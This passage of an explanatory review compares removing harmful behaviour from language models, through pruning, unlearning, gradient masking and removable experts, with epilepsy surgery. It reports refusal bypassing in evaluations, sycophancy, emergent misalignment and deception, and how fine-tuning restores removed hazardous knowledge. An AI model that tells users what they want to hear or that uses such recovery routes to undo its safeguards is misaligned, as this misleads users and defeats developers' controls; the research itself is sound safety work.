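Some of those weights also contribute to useful behaviour, so the researchers scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions. This time they ignored the sign, because a strong effect in either direction suggests that a weight matters. They exempted the highest-scoring weights from pruning. This left 0.0005–0.001% of all weights to prune, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

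The exemption seems to spare most of the candidates. For the 8-billion-weight model, the researchers started with the 0.004% of weights that contributed most to harmful responses. If they pruned at most 0.001% of the model's weights, roughly three-quarters or more of the candidates were exempt because they also ranked among the 0.07% most important for harmless tasks. Surgeons make a similar compromise when they operate near language areas.

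Each score estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay the same. Removing tens of thousands together could have a different effect, so the researchers tested models pruned at various cut-offs and kept the cut-off that gave the best balance. Surgeons looking for the epileptogenic zone can't try several resections and keep the best one.

### The effect on harmful responses

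The main experiments used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. All three models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The researchers tested the models with their refusals bypassed, because a model that only refused more often would look safer without having lost any ability. An automated classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, based on how readily the model complied and how specific and relevant its answer was. On the requests used to choose the cut-offs, pruning could lower the average score by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen and 91% in the larger Qwen, while lowering scores on a trivia test by no more than five percentage points.

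Pruning was less effective on new requests, probably in part because the researchers had chosen the cut-offs to suit the earlier ones. In a test with 150 new requests, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the measured harmfulness remained. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. In further tests with other ways of bypassing refusals, the reduction ranged from 32% to over 99%.

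The pruned models usually refused harmful requests. When they could not refuse, their answers were often too vague or repetitive to be useful. But much of the knowledge was still there, since further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour.

When the researchers chose which weights to prune using only requests for malware, the model also became worse at producing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Shared examples don't explain this, because the researchers had removed requests that belonged to both the category used for pruning and the one used for testing. The sets of weights found for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with those found for trivia questions. A developer might therefore be able to weaken a model's ability to answer kinds of harmful requests that the developer had not foreseen.

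The important weights are few, but they are not in one place. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the researchers tested whether pruning only the chosen weights within a continuous range of layers would work as well as pruning them all. In Llama, the smallest range that worked as well was half of the model. In the two Qwen models, even the best half did not work as well. The same kind of search found a narrow range for refusal, so it can detect a compact location when there is one.

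The harmful ability depends on a small number of weights, so pruning can work. But those weights are spread through the network, which complicates the premise that the harm has a local source. A surgeon could not remove a target spread out like that without cutting through a lot of healthy tissue.

### What the models lost

Orgad and colleagues gave the pruned models 17 tests of general ability, including mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reasoning. Most scores fell only slightly, and instruction-following fell the most. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen. The average score on a set of basic reasoning and language tests fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen.

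The researchers found a much bigger problem with a more specific test. They wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but neither had apologized before pruning, and afterwards the smaller one apologized in 73% of its responses and the larger one in 46%.

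The general tests would not have revealed this loss. How much it matters depends on what the model is for. A pruned Llama might be acceptable as a programming assistant, but a bank could hardly use it to advise customers.

The researchers also tested whether the pruned models still understood harm. Asked to explain why a request was harmful, Llama scored 4.6 out of 5 before pruning and 4.2 afterwards, and the smaller Qwen fell from 5.0 to 3.9. At first the pruned models refused nearly all such questions, so these scores come from tests that bypassed the refusals. After pruning, Llama also wrongly labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

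Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content and understanding it depend largely on different weights. The results support this, but the separation is incomplete. A company that used the pruned Llama to moderate content would flag about a third of harmless requests like those in the test.

### Controls

A large model might lose some abilities whenever someone deletes enough weights. To rule out this explanation, the researchers pruned random weights that matched the original set in number, size and position in the network. Harmful responses and general abilities barely changed. Most individual weights in a large network evidently matter very little, so the original effect came from the choice of weights.

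They also left the top-scoring weights alone and pruned the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmful responses too, but by less, especially in the Qwen models. Higher-scoring weights therefore contribute more to the behaviour, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that support it and weights that don't.

The method might also be able to remove any ability cleanly, in which case its success would reveal nothing special about harmful responses. The researchers tested this by pruning the weights that scored highest for answering trivia questions. As factual accuracy fell, the unrelated ability to produce harmful responses fell roughly in proportion in all three models, so the method did not remove factual knowledge cleanly.

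The ability to recognize harmful requests also could not always be removed cleanly. The researchers could prune it from the smaller Qwen with little effect on the model's other harm-related abilities. In Llama, harm recognition, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the text declined together, and all three collapsed with heavier pruning. A developer who cleanly removes an ability from one model therefore can't assume that the same will be possible in another.

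### Why alignment training makes removal easier

Separability is how far a behaviour can be reduced by removing weights before other abilities suffer. To measure it, Orgad and colleagues pruned more and more weights and tracked harmful responses and trivia accuracy. If the behaviour is separable, harmful responses nearly disappear with little change in trivia accuracy, whereas both decline together if the behaviour is entangled with other abilities.

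They found that separability increases with alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In one comparison that allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to five points, pruning reduced harmful responses by 92% in the aligned Llama but by only 48% in the version without alignment training.

The best evidence comes from OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published copies saved at successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In direct preference optimization, it learns to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning follows. The table shows how much pruning reduced harmful responses when refusals were bypassed. It also includes Mistral, which learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training.

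| Model | Reduction, losing up to 5 points in trivia | Reduction, losing up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B after preference optimization | 83% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 73% | 96% |

Orgad and colleagues propose that the ability to produce harmful responses becomes separate from a model's other abilities in two steps. Alignment training first teaches the model to refuse but leaves the harmful ability mostly unchanged. Pruning at this stage works mainly by making refusals more likely, so it has much less effect once someone bypasses them. Further training then concentrates the harmful ability in a smaller set of weights that other abilities depend on less. Preference optimization may do this because it directly contrasts good and bad responses, but the researchers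 have not isolated the cause.

The OLMo results are inconclusive because each later copy has also had more training of every kind. The Qwen versions without alignment training already refused 40–48% of harmful requests, which suggests that their original training data included examples of refusals. That could explain why harmful responses were easy to separate even in these versions, which would otherwise count against the theory. A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model for the same length of time and give only one safety training.

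One objection to the comparison with surgery is that a model has no long illness during which useful functions can move elsewhere. If the theory is right, this objection is weaker, because alignment training might play a similar role by separating useful abilities from harmful ones before pruning. It would then make sense to prune a model after alignment training, not before.

Success also depends on the model's size. Among Qwen models, the researchers could not separate harmful responses from other abilities at 1.5 billion weights, and at 7 billion they could do so only with considerable side effects. Separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. Nobody knows whether this trend continues in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

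### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports may start recommending scams to people who ask how to make money quickly.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning could prevent this spread. They used three sets of 6,000 examples, one each of bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it respond to the prompts from the other 1,000. They used those responses to score the weights of the original model. Then they pruned the original and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

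The pruned models gave fewer misaligned answers to open-ended questions on other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice also limited the effect of training on another. Random pruning had no such effect, and pruning the weights for harmful responses helped only occasionally, so harmful responses and this broader misalignment seem to depend mostly on different weights. The side effects varied, but the smaller Qwen became clearly worse at programming when the researchers pruned it using the extreme sports examples.

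The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice in the examples. A model trained on bad medical advice remained dangerous to patients, but its bad behaviour was less likely to spread to other subjects. This is like stopping a seizure from spreading while leaving its source in place. The models also had to be pruned before they were trained on the bad advice, as if a surgeon had to operate before the disease began. This was possible only because the researchers could first let a copy of the model develop the problem.

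### Narrow and broad abilities

Harmful responses might be unusually easy to separate because alignment training singles them out. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove 24 ordinary abilities from a version of Llama with only 1 billion weights. They did not set weights to zero. They trained a small correction to each of the model's weight matrices, the tables in which it stores its weights:

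*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *W* is the original matrix, α sets the size of the correction, and *r* is the correction's rank, which limits how complex it can be. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. With *r* = 2, *B* has 2,000 rows and two columns, and *A* has two rows and 2,000 columns, so 8,000 numbers determine the correction. The correction can change every weight in the matrix, but only in a simple pattern.

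The training makes the correct answer to a question less likely relative to a wrong one, and it penalizes corrections that have much effect on ordinary text. To check for damage, Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next word. The model's perplexity was 11.1 before the edits, which means it was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely words.

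| Ability targeted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100% | 0% | 11.1 |
| Moral reasoning | 94% | 19% | 11.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 94% | 52% | 11.3 |
| Dialogue | 83% | 0% | 13.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 62% | 24% | 17.2 |
| Language generation | 100% | 78% | 50.6 |

Removing the model's mathematical ability did no measurable damage to its general use of language. But reducing its accuracy in language generation by less than a quarter more than quadrupled its perplexity. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the "broad, shared circuitry" that generating language requires. Removing an ability that almost every task uses harms those tasks too, as with unit *v* in the toy network.

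The pattern has exceptions. Dialogue is a broad ability, yet its accuracy fell to zero with only a moderate rise in perplexity. Accuracy on analogical reasoning fell by less than five points, and accuracy on spatial reasoning improved slightly.

The 0% for mathematics is also less convincing than it looks. Fu and colleagues counted the model as correct if it assigned the right answer a higher probability than one wrong alternative, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the edited model systematically assigned higher probabilities to the wrong answers, which may require some remaining ability to tell them from the right ones.

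Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about shared components in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Using a method from brain imaging, they gave 20 language models stories that required theory of mind and comparison stories that did not, and looked for the units whose responses differed most between the two. They then zeroed up to 1% of each model's units.

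The models became worse at theory of mind, as expected, but also at pragmatic reasoning, which includes understanding irony and hints. Scores on two general language tests did not clearly fall. One explanation is that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning rely on some of the same units. If so, removing one ability would damage the other, however precisely the researcher chose the units.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. When Tsvilodub and colleagues instead removed an equal number of the units that responded least to the difference between the stories, performance fell almost as much. They also could not show that pragmatic reasoning suffered more than general language ability. In a further test on some of the models, the ability to track objects in a story also declined, so the shared units may do something more basic than reasoning about minds.

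### Twenty neurons and two behaviours

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a particularly clear case of a behaviour that relies on a shared component. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. They examined the neurons in the part of each layer that processes one word at a time, of which the model has 147,000.

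Researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one with a true statement and the other with a false one, and recorded how much each neuron's activity changed. They scored each neuron by multiplying this change by how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards starting its answer with "No" instead of "Yes". A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer.

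The researchers then asked the model 30 factual questions that it answered correctly, and challenged each answer by suggesting a wrong one. The unaltered model gave in on 11 (36.7%). After the researchers switched off 20 neurons, it gave in on none, though with only 30 questions its true rate of giving in could still be as high as about 10%.

By this test, the removal fully succeeded, but switching off just ten of the neurons also stopped the model from correcting users who began with a false claim. On 200 such prompts, its correction rate fell from 51.5% to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model reconsider a statement when it encounters a contradiction. Reconsidering helps when the user is wrong from the start, but does harm when the user disputes a correct answer from the model.

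The altered model retained the underlying facts. When the researchers suggested that London was the capital of France, its reply first agreed and then gave the capital as Paris. The neurons seem to control how the model responds to a claim, with geographical facts stored elsewhere.

If the bad behaviour and the good one depend on the same process, no choice among these neurons would remove the bad one and keep the good one. Doubling the activity of ten neurons, instead of switching them off, raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. But if the researchers' explanation is right, doubling it might also make the model more likely to give in when challenged.

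The removal was less complete in a model with 4 billion weights. It gave in 60% of the time before the researchers switched off 50 neurons, and 16.7% of the time afterwards. In the same model, they found high-scoring neurons for factual recall, mathematics and writing code, but switching them off did not affect those abilities.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a behaviour depends on a few neurons when late training has taught the model to act against an earlier tendency. A model first learns to continue text plausibly, which may include agreeing with a false statement, and later learns to resist agreeing. Knowledge of facts and mathematics comes mostly from the earlier stage and involves many parts of the network. Their suggestion fits the finding that harmful responses become more separable with alignment training, though the two groups studied different models and behaviours.

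### Finding a behaviour and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing where a model stores a fact did not help researchers change it. They studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 as the location of the Space Needle. They add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

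Next, they edited individual layers to make the model give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the tracing results. At the layer where developers normally made such edits, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. Editing certain layers worked well wherever tracing located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

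Replacing a fact is different from removing an ability, because a new answer can override an old one that is still in the network. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, and the choice of layer again mattered far more than tracing.

Later work partly supports this warning. Fu and colleagues used eight standard methods, including causal tracing, to find the ten components most important to an ability, and then disrupted them with noise. One task was to work out who receives an object in a sentence such as "Alice gave a book to". The noise reduced accuracy by 18 to 38 percentage points, depending on the method, and raised perplexity from 11 to between 20 and 210. The correction, which was trained to spare other abilities, reduced accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11. But noise is much cruder than a trained correction, so the comparison does not show that the eight methods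 chose the wrong components.

Orgad and colleagues' method avoids some of the problem because it directly estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, rather than locating where the model stores information. The random control confirms that this estimate is useful. Hase and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out targeted pruning, but it does mean that knowing where a behaviour appears in a network is not enough to plan its removal.

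Researchers also disagree about where some behaviours are. Liu and colleagues found their sycophancy neurons in the parts of the layers that process each word separately, but they searched only those parts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) instead points to the heads, which carry information between words. It relies on probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from a component's activity whether a response is sycophantic. A probe can detect this information in a component that has no influence on the response, so the researchers also altered the activity to test its effect.

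O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used probes to select about 3% of the neurons in Gemma 2, again outside the attention heads. They then fine-tuned only those neurons on examples of non-sycophantic responses. In the 2-billion-weight version, the share of sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50% on questions about language research and philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. Each question offered two choices, so choosing at random would also give 50%.

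For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned 48 attention heads selected by another method, and none of the three scores changed by more than two points. This is some evidence against targeting attention heads in that model, though different heads or different training might have worked. The evidence on sycophancy does not yet point to one target, and an epilepsy team would usually not operate without such agreement.

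## Does the removed behaviour come back?

A network can make up for a missing part in two ways. In self-repair, later components partly compensate as the network runs, without any change to the weights. In relearning, further training changes the remaining weights until the behaviour returns. Any test done after the removal already includes the effect of self-repair, but relearning may happen long after the developer finishes testing, much as seizures can return years after an operation.

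### Self-repair in a single run

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. Its ablation effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

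Later layers partly compensated for the loss. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer contributed more after they ablated an earlier one. Near the end of the network, some of the parts that process each word separately normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. It surprised them because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so teaches a network to cope with missing parts.

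Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined it as:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Without compensation, ablating it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

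Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the effect came from a step that involves no compensating component. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its internal activity by a measure of that activity's overall size. Removing a head usually reduces this size, so the remaining contributions count for more. If the size falls from 10 to 9, each grows by about 11%. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output, and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

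### Backup or counterweight?

These findings fit two accounts of what a compensating component does. Suppose component A, a later component B and the rest of the network all contribute to the score of the correct answer. B might be a backup that does nothing until A's signal has almost disappeared, or a counterweight that always subtracts half of what A adds. Each sum in the table lists the contributions of A, B and the rest, in that order.

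| | A intact | A at half strength | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B is a counterweight | 4 − 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

Removing A lowers the score by 2 in both cases, although A had contributed 4. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated networks would measure 2 points of self-repair either way. To tell a backup from a counterweight, the researcher has to weaken A without removing it.

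Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict. They describe the result with a straight line:

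*E* = own + *γλ*

Here *E* is the component's contribution. The strength of the core signal, *λ*, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when it favours the wrong verdict as strongly as it had favoured the right one. "Own" is the component's contribution when the core signal is neutral. The slope *γ* is the component's response to the core neurons, and it is negative for a counterweight. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. One neuron in Gemma 2 went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and reversed the signal.

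Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core neurons. The researchers fitted each line using three signal strengths and tested it at two in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A backup that switched on suddenly would not produce such a line, though some gentle curves might fit about as well. The strength of the response was also partly predictable from the weights, without running the model.

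On this account, much apparent self-repair occurs because another component was already opposing the removed one and ablation ends that opposition, not because the network reacts to damage. Hemispherectomy can give a similar impression of repair when it reveals abilities that had already moved to the healthy hemisphere.

Ahmad and colleagues also offer a reason why earlier measurements were so noisy. Setting a neuron to zero may not neutralise its signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. The neutral value is then 5, and zero is far below even the value for false statements. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the model strongly towards "false", and the size of the push differs from one pair of statements to the next.

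The researchers' evidence comes mainly from one task and from the single word the model gives as its verdict. They also selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so other components may behave differently. However, they retested a GPT-2 circuit in which other researchers had reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

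Self-repair mainly makes it harder for a developer to find the components behind a harmful behaviour. When researchers ablate a component, others can compensate for part of the loss, so the component may seem unimportant and be left in place. Self-repair is less of a threat after pruning. Orgad and colleagues measured how harmful their models were after pruning them, so their results already include the effect of any such compensation.

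### Relearning after pruning

Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples largely restored harmful responses in the models that Orgad and colleagues had pruned. But their automated classifier overestimated the recovery, because it gave high scores to answers that had the form of a harmful response but little of the content. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The classifier scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, respectively. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model wrote one condemning it, yet scored higher than the unpruned model, which had complied.

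The researchers therefore had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to a malicious user. The median rating was 9 for unpruned models that had received the same fine-tuning. The pruned models scored lower, and more of their answers were rated between 1 and 4.

The recovery supports Orgad and colleagues' view that much of the knowledge survived pruning, since a small set of fine-tuning examples could hardly have taught the models everything they later wrote in response to other requests. The lower ratings are harder to interpret, because pruning may have destroyed some of the knowledge or the fine-tuning may have been too brief to make all of it usable again.

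Kapelko tested the effect of repeatedly removing a behaviour from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights, and training it back in. The behaviour was giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activity into features that researchers may be able to interpret. Each cycle removed up to 50 features linked to deception, limited so that perplexity would not rise too far. The model then trained for five rounds on only false statements.

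The deception score fell sharply after every removal but recovered within a few rounds of training, often to a higher level than before. It showed no lasting decline over ten cycles. Perplexity on ordinary text rose 36%, from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and that removing it damages other abilities.

The experiment does not establish this. Most of the rise in perplexity came during the retraining, and training any small model only on false statements might make it worse at ordinary text. Kapelko did not retrain an unablated model for comparison, and acknowledges that removing random features would have been a useful control. The behaviour's return is unsurprising, because the retraining taught it directly.

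The deception score divides a feature's highest activity on false statements by its average activity on true ones, so a feature that behaved identically on both, with a maximum of 10 and an average of 0.5, would still score 20. The score also measures activity inside the model, not how often the model gives false answers. Kapelko notes that the definition of deception is narrow and that a larger model might recover differently.

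The study gives more convincing evidence that a developer who wants to prune a model again after fine-tuning would probably have to repeat the search for the right weights. Kapelko first tried to block the same features in every cycle, but a single round of retraining had changed the model so much that the old list no longer applied, and perplexity rose to 120.

### Erased or only blocked?

Pruning can stop a behaviour while leaving part of its mechanism intact. In the pruned toy network, unit *u* still detects complaints, so restoring one connection would bring the insults back.

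A removed behaviour can return because the network kept some of what it had learned or because it learned the behaviour again from scratch. One way to tell these apart is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test whether it also recalls the others. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, using invented names and random birth years so that knowing one answer would not help with another.

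A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights originally answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. The researchers applied RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a standard unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when it processes unwanted material and keeps that activity close to normal on other text. Accuracy fell to 36.3%. After retraining on some of the birth years, the model correctly answered 88.5% of the questions about the others. It could not have worked out those years from the retraining data, so most of the facts must still have been in its weights.

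Guo and colleagues attribute such recoveries to "cover layers". They think unlearning mostly changes a few layers, which then suppress the output while other layers keep the knowledge. Their method finds the blocks of layers most sensitive to the unwanted facts and places each one in a copy of the original model. It then freezes the rest of the copy and repeats the unlearning, so that only the block can change. With this method, retraining raised accuracy on the birth years from 36.9% to 43.9%. In a second model, however, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 47.1%, slightly above the final figure for a simpler method.

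How quickly a model relearns an ability is also informative if it can be compared with a model that never had that ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs in both languages were almost the same. Judged by its outputs alone, the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean, but it learned Korean much faster than the English-only model when both were fine-tuned on it. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

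This result weakens any claim of removal based only on a model's outputs, because a model can behave almost exactly as if it had never learned something and still be much closer to doing it again.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. This third network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

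A developer would not normally have a perfect English-only model to imitate, so the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning. With each of three unlearning methods, the fresh student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. This is probably because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs no longer contain any Korean, the student cannot acquire what remains in the teacher's weights. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had left more of the unwanted ability or damaged the wanted ones.

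Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise. They partly scramble the unlearned model and then train it to imitate its earlier self:

new weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *αβN*

Here *N* is random noise and *β* controls its size. The more important setting is *α*, which leaves the weights unchanged at 0 and replaces them entirely with noise at 1. If *α* is 0.6, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. A higher *α* makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities.

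At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60–80% as much computation as retraining, and labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a developer to check all of it.

The results were less impressive in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied the method to a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and tried to remove knowledge covered by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in developing weapons. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little after scrambling it, since they used only 0.015% as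 much text as in its original training.

### Giving unwanted knowledge its own weights

Developers can try to keep unwanted knowledge separate from the start. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small part of the network. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for this.

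The method is called selective gradient masking and is a form of gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of training text can change. It treats three groups of articles differently:

- Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights.
- One-tenth of the other articles pass through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them.
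- The remaining articles can change any weight, as in normal training.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Labels are never perfect, and an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology. The method still works fairly well because text tends to change the weights already used for its subject. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from that text as a normal model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had just 64 million weights.

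The researchers then fine-tuned the Wikipedia model to see how quickly it would relearn biology. It took 350 steps to match a model trained on everything, while a model that had unlearned biology through RMU took only 50. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps, so by this measure deleting the reserved weights worked as well as never training on the material.

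Some of this resistance may be due to the model being slightly weaker. On general subjects, it performed like a normal model trained with about 5% less computation, and Shilov and colleagues put the slowdown in training at 6%. It did much worse in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where it performed like a normal model trained with 38% less computation. The figure was 67% for a model trained without any articles on those subjects, and 7% for one whose training left out only the articles labelled as biology.

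The model is tiny by current standards and was too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured only how well it predicted text. No method of this kind prevents a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Selective gradient masking doesn't help with a model that already exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate hazardous knowledge after training. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they studied have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token, plus one that is always active.

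The researchers find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They copy eight of these in every layer and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, while general text passes through and changes only the original experts. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the copies. The researchers can then delete the copies or keep them in a separate version for authorized users.

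A control experiment suggests that the copies hold some of the knowledge. In a model called Intern-S2, deleting them lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. But random guessing would score 25%, so most of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the model. The researchers had to apply a light version of RMU to what remained, which lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

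Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. "Experts kept during fine-tuning" means the researchers put the copies back for fine-tuning and then deleted them again.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
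| RMU alone, before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| Removable experts, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| After fine-tuning, experts kept during fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| After fine-tuning, experts already deleted | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

The figures for RMU alone are strong evidence that it had blocked Qwen3.5's knowledge of hazardous biology without erasing it. The model regained almost all of its accuracy on the subject from training that was not about biology. Nobody was trying to restore the knowledge, so this recovery resembles a seizure relapse more closely than the deliberate retraining in the other experiments does.

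Removable experts did better, but the most favourable figures are for cases where the developer does the fine-tuning and deletes the copies just before release. During fine-tuning, the router can send related text to the copies, and whatever they learn is deleted with them. People who download the released model don't have the copies, so the last row is a better guide to what happens when they fine-tune it. In that row, the models regained about half to two-thirds of the accuracy they had lost. An attacker who trained the model on hazardous material might recover more.

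The method worked better for cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 stayed below 30% after fine-tuning with the experts kept. But in Gemma 4, it beat the best ordinary unlearning method by only 1.5 points.

Deeper removal also did more damage to the models' performance on neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the models' scores. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects after the researchers deleted the copies and applied RMU, compared with 85.8% after the same RMU treatment alone. On all other subjects, the two versions' scores differed by one point.

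## Where does the comparison between tissue and weights fail?

Some differences between brains and neural networks make a harmful part easier to remove from a network than from a patient, and others make it harder. A developer who relies on surgical results could therefore be too pessimistic about one premise of the argument and too optimistic about another.

### Shared space and shared use

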